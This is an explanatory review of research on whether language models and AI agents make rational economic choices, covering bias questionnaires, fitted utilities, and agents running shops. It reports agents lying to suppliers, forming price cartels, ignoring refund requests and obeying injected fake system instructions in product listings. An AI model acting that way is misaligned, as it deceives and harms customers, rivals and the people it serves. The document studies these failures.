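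Centaur was much less accurate at predicting other kinds of agent. In a game where participants faced either a person or an artificial player with similar overall statistics, it predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial players' moves 35% of the time.

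## Experiments on the rationality of language models

Centaur was trained to match human choices, but most language models are built for other purposes and might err as people do, err in different ways, or meet the normative standard. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic problems from psychology and found that it often did as well as people, though small changes to a problem could make it fail badly. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that earlier models made human-like mistakes on trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem, while ChatGPT mostly avoided them. Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the revealed preference test and found that its choices were more consistent than people's.

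Later experiments cover more models and more kinds of error, and their results do not all agree. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so how scores change from weaker to stronger models is now more informative than any single score.

### Preferences and beliefs

Stronger models seem to reason better about probabilities but to make more human-like choices. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 questions from research on human biases to 12 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each family, all from 2022 to 2024. Every model answered every question 100 times, with some randomness in its output.

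Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. The other ten were about beliefs and included the selection task, a conjunction problem similar to the Linda problem, and tests of anchoring and base rates. Bini and colleagues called an answer rational if it fitted expected utility or Bayes' rule, human-like if it was the mistake most people make, and "other" if it was neither.

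One preference question, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two versions. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the second, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between gaining $1,500 in total and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same all 100 times, while Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both.

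The table gives the number of questions on which each of the four large recent models mostly answered in a particular way.

| Model | Preferences: mostly rational (of 6) | Preferences: mostly human-like (of 6) | Beliefs: mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

All four models solved the conjunction problem every time, and all but Llama always solved the selection task, which few of Wason's students got right. All four also showed ambiguity aversion every time, preferring known odds to unknown ones. In the classic demonstration, people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both choices, because if red is less likely than 50%,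 black must be more likely.

A few answers were neither rational nor typical of people. On a question about tiny chances of large gains and losses, Claude and Gemini never gave the rational answer or the human one.

Most surprisingly, the large recent models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer rationally on beliefs but 23 points less likely on preferences. The smaller recent models differed from the large ones in the same directions. Among people, by contrast, the more able students were less swayed by the wording of the disease problem.

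Six questions are too few to establish a general law about preferences, and asking one model the same question 100 times is not like asking 100 people. The comparison by size is also rough, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, yet GPT-4o scores higher in their own table on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their scoring is strict too, because they would count the answers of an agent that gambled in both versions of the $1,500 question as "other", even though the agent could be maximising expected utility with a taste for risk.

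The answer format may also have held the models back. The prompt asked for a choice, then a level of confidence, then an explanation. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so these models had to choose before they wrote any reasoning. Models that reason at length before they answer might do better on both kinds of question.

### Forecasts, investments and good advice

Bini and colleagues also used two tasks closer to finance. In one, six models that could read charts saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule

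xₜ = ρ × xₜ₋₁ + a random shock

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of each value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. Someone who believes that ρ is 0.6 will forecast 30. People make this kind of mistake, especially when the true ρ is low.

The smaller models also overestimated how long the effects of past values would last, while the forecasts of the three larger ones were close to the best possible. But the larger models made the same error when they had to forecast five steps ahead. Telling them the form of the rule made their short-range forecasts worse, although the same information does not affect people's forecasts.

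In the other task, models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. People invested more in stocks whose most eye-catching daily returns were good. Larger models came closer to this pattern than smaller ones, but the larger GPT and Gemini models still did not favour such stocks.

Bini and colleagues tried to correct these errors with a single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over all 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 on questions about beliefs. For three questions based on prospect theory, they also added a four-step guide to calculating expected utility, which did not help. In another version, they added a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, and rational answers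 fell by 29 percentage points while human-like answers rose by 20.

Bini and colleagues attribute the result to information overload. The summary may also have made human choices seem like the expected continuation of the text. In either case, a model can be given the standard and still not apply it.

### Moral choices

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that some errors are stronger in models than in people, and that others have no human counterpart. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

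In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models chose more altruistically than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule, such as a rule against causing harm, conflicted with a better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting.

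A second study, with 474 people, separated this tendency from a simpler tendency to answer "no" however a question is worded. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping. Unlike people, most of the models tended to answer "no" to both, which amounts to giving opposite advice.

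To see why both wordings are necessary, suppose a model answers as follows.

| Question | Share of "no" answers | Share in favour of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Should I leave the meeting to help? | 80% | 20% |
| Should I stay in the meeting and not help? | 60% | 60% |

On average the model favours helping 40% of the time, which measures its preference for action. The 40-point gap between the rows measures its bias towards answering "no". An experimenter who used only the first question would conclude that the model strongly opposed helping.

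The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on Reddit. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the models again showed both biases and that people showed neither.

To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the original text predictor, the version trained as a chatbot, and Centaur. They concluded that the biases probably come from chatbot training. This complicates Bini and colleagues' untested suggestion that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human. Chatbot training may teach a model to be cautious in ways that raters like but that do not match what people would choose themselves. Comparing versions of one model cannot settle the question, because other developers train their chatbots differently.

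Omission bias is not clearly an error. Many moral philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that view contradicts no axiom of rational choice. Reversing one's advice because "leave" and "stay" are swapped in the question is much harder to defend.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether human biases should be removed from models at all. They argue that shortcuts often serve people well and that a model without them is not neutral. In their example, a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Always holding course is a moral choice, as is turning. They propose keeping a bias wherever it works well in practice. Somebody must then decide what counts as working well, which they admit will vary between groups and situations.

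This warning against treating every departure from a textbook rule as a defect is fair. It applies best to biases that suit some environment, as the recognition rule can. Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, such as the bias towards "no", but they do not describe a setting where that bias would be useful.

### Fitting a utility function to a model

The experiments so far test models for particular mistakes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether a single utility function can describe a model's stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

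Models do not always give the same answer, so each outcome x gets a range of utilities instead of a fixed number. The range is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Suppose the parrot has mean 1, a free lunch has mean 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If the parrot's mean were 2, it should do so about 98% of the time.

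The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask about a pair of outcomes several times, in both orders, and record how often the model chooses each one.
2. Repeat this for many pairs, concentrating on those likely to be most informative.
3. Find the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices.
4. Check how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

The fit and other signs of coherence improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a preference cycle like the pizza eater's. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of the groups would form a cycle.

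Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. This is a meaningful test because the gaps between utilities were inferred from how reliably the model preferred one outcome to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method infers them from choices between lotteries, and the two methods can disagree. The pattern also appeared when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates.

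Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, some of them alarming. For each kind of good, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

where N is the quantity. If the curve for Japanese lives is ln N + 2.3 and the curve for American lives is ln N, then one Japanese life is worth about ten American ones, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. They report a rate of roughly this size for GPT-4o. They also say that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks directly.

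The results on time show that coherence of one kind can rise together with a well-known human inconsistency. Models chose between $1,000 now and other sums after 1 to 60 months. As models grew, their choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better, which is how people tend to discount the future. In this pattern, a sum X after n months is worth

X / (1 + k × n)

If k is 0.2, $1,100 in one month is worth $917 now, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. But $1,100 in 13 months is worth $306 and $1,000 in 12 months is worth only $294, so a year ahead the agent prefers to wait the extra month for $1,100. After the year has passed, its preference will reverse, and it may pay to undo its earlier choice.

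This agent's preferences form a valid ranking at any one moment, so it will appear coherent if it is asked every question at once. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent discount curve from their main analysis, so the trend applies only to models that had one.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A utility function fitted to averaged answers can look stable even when the individual answers are not. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. They were criticising studies other than *Utility Engineering*, but that work also relies on choices between two labelled options.

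Mazeika and colleagues addressed one part of the problem, the effect of option order, by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time when it is listed first and 20% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, which counts as a slight preference for the parrot. A ranking built from such averages could be free of cycles even though a user who reversed the options would usually get the opposite answer.

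The objection is weaker for the largest models. A model can choose an outcome near 100% of the time on average only if it chooses that outcome in both orders, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive after averaging. But decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness, the axiom that Thornley thinks an AI could safely violate, because a model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B".

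Models sometimes decline to answer, so some researchers require an answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude occasionally replied that they had no moral preferences, and the researchers repeated the request until the models chose. Bini and colleagues told models always to give a number in the forecasting and investment tasks. People in experiments also have to pick an option, but a model's refusal might better predict how it would behave with a user who did not insist.

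### Splitting error into bias and variance

Averaging removes the variation between one attempt and the next, which is what Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. In place of the opinions that Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had collected in his survey, they used a formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its individual answers scatter around that average. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and four models each answer it four times.

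| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 10, 12, 10, 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The model that always answers 13 resembles an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal. The one that alternates between 7 and 13 makes errors of the same size but in no consistent direction. The model in the last row is far more accurate than the one above it, yet it scores higher on incoherence, because its bias has fallen more than its variance.

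Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and questions about AI safety, as well as SWE-bench, in which a model must repair real software. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distance with a measure of the difference between probabilities. Other versions of the formula gave similar results.

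Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each science question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The same happened when they split attempts at each software repair by the number of actions. Differences in difficulty between questions or repairs cannot explain these results, but the extra reasoning or actions may not have caused them either. A model that happens to start with an unpromising approach may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer.

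Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose noisily. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn where to go sooner than how to get there reliably.

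Combining several attempts can reduce variance. If the model that answered 11 and 15 instead gave the average of four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its incoherence from 31% to 10%, but its bias would not change. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance falls in this proportion for o4-mini. They point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot combine attempts, because it cannot undo the first one.

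They think their results support Sohl-Dickstein's forecast of industrial accidents. They argue partly that very few possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so training one to do so should be difficult. This proves little by itself, because very few possible systems write working software either, and training has produced some that do.

The measurements by Hägele and colleagues are better evidence, but for a narrower claim. They measured bias only on tasks with a right answer, and they believe that the models' training had not rewarded a seriously mistaken goal. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate the error as models improve. Bias can also be dangerous even when variance makes up a high share of the error. For example, if the total error falls by half and the share due to variance rises from 20% to 40%, bias falls only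 from 80 to 30 units for every 100 units of the original error.

### Answers from memory

Famous problems are a poor test of reasoning for a system trained on text from the internet. Textbooks and articles about the Linda problem or the selection task usually give the problem, the common mistake and the correct answer together. A model trained on them can give the right answer without working it out. It could also repeat the common mistake, because these texts describe it at length.

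Small changes to a problem can show whether a model is reasoning or recalling an answer. In the original selection task, the right choice is D and 7, and the usual mistake is D and 3. If the rule is changed to "no card with a D has a 3 on the back", D and 3 becomes the right choice, because only a card with both would break the rule. A model that had memorised "D and 7" would fail. Similarly, a model that recommends switching in the Monty Hall problem even when the host opens a door at random is probably reciting a memorised answer.

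The forecasting task of Bini and colleagues partly avoids the problem of memorised answers because they generated the series themselves, so no model could have read the answers. The three larger models forecast well one step ahead but made human-like errors five steps ahead. The same models gave mostly rational answers to at least eight of the ten published belief questions. Memorised answers would produce this contrast, but a longer forecast from a chart may also simply be harder.

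Memory also complicates the interpretation of *Utility Engineering*. Although the outcomes it uses are not famous puzzles, human writing contains many judgements about which things are better than others. A model that had learned the typical ranking would pass the tests for transitivity whether or not it had aims of its own. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models are more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. They think the result reflects more than copied opinion, because the utilities also predict choices between lotteries and some answers to open questions. They could also read the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple statistical method, which shows that the models contain this information but not that they use it to choose.

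### Where the studies conflict

Mazeika and colleagues find that coherence rises with scale, Hägele and colleagues find that it sometimes falls, and Bini and colleagues find that preferences become less rational. Most of the conflict between these findings disappears when we compare what each study measured.

| Study | What counts as success | Change as models grow or advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | Answers to classic questions fit expected utility or probability theory | Better on beliefs, worse on preferences |
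| Mazeika and colleagues | Averaged choices between outcomes fit one utility function | Better |
| Hägele and colleagues | A small share of the error comes from variation between attempts | Better on easy questions, level or worse on the hardest |

The same model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle, gamble when a choice mentions losses but not when it mentions gains, and give a different wrong answer each time it tries a hard chemistry problem. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues count. A list with only one description of each outcome can't show whether a model would rank the same outcome differently under another description, which the $1,500 question tests.

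Studies still disagree on whether larger language models follow expected utility theory more closely. Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models value lotteries more as the theory requires, while Bini and colleagues find more violations in their large recent models. The two studies share some models but use different lotteries, and Bini and colleagues took theirs from papers that chose them because people get them wrong. A model might follow the theory for most lotteries but violate it in these well-known cases. Testing it on new lotteries with the same structure as the well-known ones would show whether the violations come from the structure or from the familiar text.

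None of the questionnaires shows that a model acts on the preferences it reports. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' judgements of particular cases did not match the abstract principles they endorsed, and other work in which models changed their moral justifications depending on who appeared to be asking. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a question about its own disconnection. Averaging such answers could still produce a definite utility for being switched off.

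GPT-4o's supposed exchange rate between lives would be good to test directly. Researchers could ask the model to divide a medical charity's budget between countries, telling it how many lives each grant would save but not asking about its preferences. If it spent far more to save a Japanese life than an American one, the fitted utilities would have predicted its action better than its denial did. If it treated the two lives equally, the exchange rate would describe only how it answers questions with two options.

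## Observations of AI agents making economic decisions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account, so it can act on its choices rather than only state them in a questionnaire. Researchers have watched agents shop, negotiate and run small businesses, and have compared their behavior with what a consistent buyer or seller would do.

### Shopping from a screen

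In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop. An AI agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and had to buy one for a typical person. In the simplest test, the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. The table gives the share of trials in which each model failed to choose that listing. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time.

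| Model | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each miss is a dominated choice. Newer models mostly missed less often, although Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the better rating more often than its predecessor did. Some agents explained their choices as if all the products were the same. Others noticed the lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or preferred the "standard" price. A person might also distrust a bargain, but a 1% discount gives little reason for suspicion.

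Allouah and colleagues then showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ordinary, differing products, and varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels at random. They modelled the chance of choosing product j as

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k))

where k runs over all eight products and U is a score that adds up the effects of each feature. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the right half of the page. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner did about five times as well in the middle of the top row. By the fitted scores, a place in the top row made up for roughly a doubling of the price with Claude and GPT-4.1, and for a 17% increase with Gemini.

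Product labels also affected the models' choices. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, adding the shop's "Overall Pick" label raised the rate to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. To test the effect of wording, Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description using only its real features. The product's share of sales rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 22 points.

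Responding to an endorsement can be sensible, because it may contain information about quality. A preference for the top row might also suit real shops, which often list popular products first. The preferences for particular columns are harder to defend, as is the slight preference for the bottom row shown by a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling Claude and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference. Choices that change with the layout break the same assumption as people's answers to the disease problem, which changed with the wording.

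The fitted scores don't work as a general utility function either. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 1% discount adds only about 0.016 to a product's score. The formula therefore predicts that Claude would pick the cheapest of eight otherwise identical products about 13% of the time, but it did so in 99.5% of trials. Claude seems to find the one difference when everything else matches, and to weigh features much more loosely when products differ in several ways. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to stated preferences could fail in the same way on new kinds of choices.

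These experiments left out models that reason at length before answering, so they may overstate the errors of current agents.

### First offers and long lists

A shopping agent may also have to question sellers and compare offers that arrive at different times. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The customer's utility was

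U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of what the customer wants, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music. Buying it there for $10 gives a utility of 22 − 10 = 12. Buying it for $10 in a restaurant without music gives −10.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered total utility by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

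An ideal agent would not do worse with more options, because it could ignore the bad ones without effort. The result resembles the findings on honeybees and jays, whose choices shifted when a useless option appeared, but the cause is probably different. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's working memory and bring in poor offers early. Such a failure would come from limited computation and need not involve unstable preferences.

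Early offers matter because the agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 did so least often. When it hired contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues think the agents were satisficing, as Simon's house seller does.

Taking the first of several equal offers breaks no axiom and loses nothing. But always taking the first offer is a poor rule when later offers may be better and waiting does little harm. Suppose three suitable restaurants each quote a price that is equally likely to be anything from $8 to $14. The first quote will average $11, while the lowest of the three will average $9.50. A person who has to telephone each restaurant might reasonably accept the first quote to save time, but software that can message all three at once has much less reason to.

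GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly preferred certain positions in the mock shop but showed almost no preference based on where businesses appeared in the search results. The bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the tools as well as the model.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent decided what to stock and what to charge, and talked to customers through the office messaging system, while people did the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it lost money, most sharply when it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it paid.

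The agent quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it charged $3 for a cola that staff could get free from the fridge next to it. Customers talked it into many discounts. When one of them questioned a 25% discount for employees, who made up nearly all its customers, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

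Selling below cost is a dominated strategy for an agent that cares only about money and knows its costs, but this agent may not have known them. Its reversal over discounts looks more like incoherence, since nothing about its customers had changed. But it relied on notes because it could not keep the shop's full history in memory, so it may have forgotten its decision. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. A human shopkeeper who wanted to be liked might make the same mistake. If the agent was partly trying to please customers, some of its discounts were consistent with its own aims but bad for its assigned goal.

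A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 did better. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and keep customer records. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making it follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

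Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and refunds tripled. A second copy of a model is a poor check on errors that both copies share. The two agents were also ready to lock in a price for a large January delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

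These results do not show how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions during the same period, and its staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. Futurism reports that a similar pair of agents still went broke when new customers, journalists at a newspaper, tested them. The agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

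### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also created a year-long simulation of a vending business that can be rerun from the same starting position with different models. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and a model's score is its average final balance over five runs. Each run starts with $500. Claude Opus 5 led the table in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, based on a calculation rather than on people playing.

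The benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can stay coherent over a long period. Current agents can keep the business going through thousands of messages, which suggests some consistency. But profit also depends on negotiating and forecasting, and an agent that consistently follows a mediocre plan will finish with little money. An average over five runs also hides how much they differ, which is the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured.

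Some lapses may come from the set-up. The summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent can see at most 69,000 tokens, or small pieces of text, at once, while a whole run produces at least 60 million. The agent therefore sees about a thousandth of its history and has to rely on notes for the rest. A person who could see so little of their past work might also change policy by accident.

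Lower earnings can reflect better conduct. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Claude models, but the company found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in several of them. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a newer model that told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price, when none had. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

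Andon Labs has a competitive version in which several agents sell on the same street and can email each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself.

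This was dishonest but not necessarily irrational. Suppose 300 customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If Sol keeps the agreement, it sells 100 drinks at a profit of $0.65 each and earns $65. If it undercuts the others by a cent, it sells 300 drinks at a profit of $0.64 each and earns $192, at least until they respond. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a seller that maximizes only its own short-term profit will break the agreement.

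More ruthless agents did not always do better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Sol won even though Opus 5 broke 11 truces and Sol broke two. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a run, which is small compared with final balances of around $7,000. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because it saw no clear penalty. Six runs are too few to tell whether honesty helped Sol or merely did it little harm.

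The rational-agent model describes these traders better than it describes the shopkeeper that gave away its stock. Agents in the 2026 security incidents also pursued goals persistently across many steps, which an average error rate would not reflect.

### Errors that do not look human

Some of the agents' failures resemble familiar human habits, such as stopping at the first acceptable offer, trusting an endorsement and giving in to a persistent customer. Others have no close human parallel. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses insert text into their descriptions that imitated system instructions and ordered agents to choose them. Human shoppers may believe a false advertisement, but they are unlikely to mistake it for an order from their employer. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the businesses that inserted these instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost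 completely resisted them.

Another open model, Qwen3-14B, criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out. In the office shop, Claude Sonnet 3.7 told customers to send money to a payment account it had invented. It later claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic staff pointed out that it could not wear clothes, it tried to email the company's security team.

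In these episodes, the agents had false beliefs about the world or themselves, or confused information with instructions. None of these errors violates transitivity or independence, and an agent with perfectly coherent preferences could still make them. Neither the axioms nor a list of human biases would have predicted these failures.

### Separating the agent from its tools

An open-ended trial can reveal such failures without anyone having to anticipate them. It also lets mistakes build up, as when an agent spends its money on stock that it cannot sell at a profit. A questionnaire that starts afresh with each question would miss both. But a trial in a real business cannot be repeated under the same conditions, and the agent's tools can cause errors that look like the model's own. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that a Gemini model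 lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it. Even if the GPT model makes money, the two results will be hard to compare because it will have served different customers at a different time of year.

A simulation can be repeated, but the agent may recognise it and behave differently. Andon Labs now copies real businesses into simulations at a chosen moment, so researchers can run several versions from the same starting point. With a copy of the office shop, they could run the same model 20 times with purchase costs shown and 20 times with them hidden. If the model sold metal cubes at a loss only when the costs were hidden, the missing information would be the cause. If it did so equally often in both cases, they could look for the cause in the model, for instance by repeating the 40 trials with a version that had not been trained as a helpful assistant.

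## Arguments over which model should predict and judge a general intelligence

Repeated trials can show why a particular agent sold metal cubes at a loss, but nobody can run such trials on an AGI before it exists. Until then, anyone who wants to predict its behaviour has to argue from a model, and researchers disagree about which to use. They also disagree about how to judge a machine's reasoning once they can observe it. The two disputes are separate, because predicting an agent's mistakes does not justify them.

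### Machines as economic agents

Economists call the perfectly rational agent in their textbooks *homo economicus*. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic version, *machina economicus*. They suggest that if it succeeds, or comes close enough, economic theory may fit machines better than it fits people. Machines could then trade under rules very different from those that suit people.

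A second-price auction illustrates the idea. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth $100 to an agent. Bidding $110 instead of $100 changes the result only if the best rival bid lies between the two. If that bid is $105, the agent wins and pays $5 more than the licence is worth. Bidding $90 changes the result only if the best rival bid lies between $90 and $100, and then the agent loses a licence it could have bought for less than it is worth. So $100 is the best bid whatever the rivals do. People often bid too much in laboratory auctions of this kind, but if a machine followed the theory, an economist who knew what the licence was worth to it could predict its bid exactly.

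The main objection is that few of an AGI's decisions will be this simple. The economist has to know what the agent values, and the auction has to be a single event. The agents in Andon Labs' simulations sold against each other repeatedly and formed cartels, and bidders who met every week might do the same. Cartels are consistent with expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine whether they will form. Parkes and Wellman's argument also depends on AI research producing rational agents. The coherence argument is meant to show why it would, but the agents that favoured the middle of a shop's top row in 2025 were still far from rational.

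### How far human psychology misleads

Human psychology might be a poor guide to AGI even if ideal rationality is also a poor one. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) want to define intelligence without reference to people, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. They point out that promises of reward and threats of punishment constrain people, but would not constrain a machine so powerful that nobody could affect whether it reached its goals. Anyone who predicted its behavior from experience with people would wrongly expect these incentives to restrain it.

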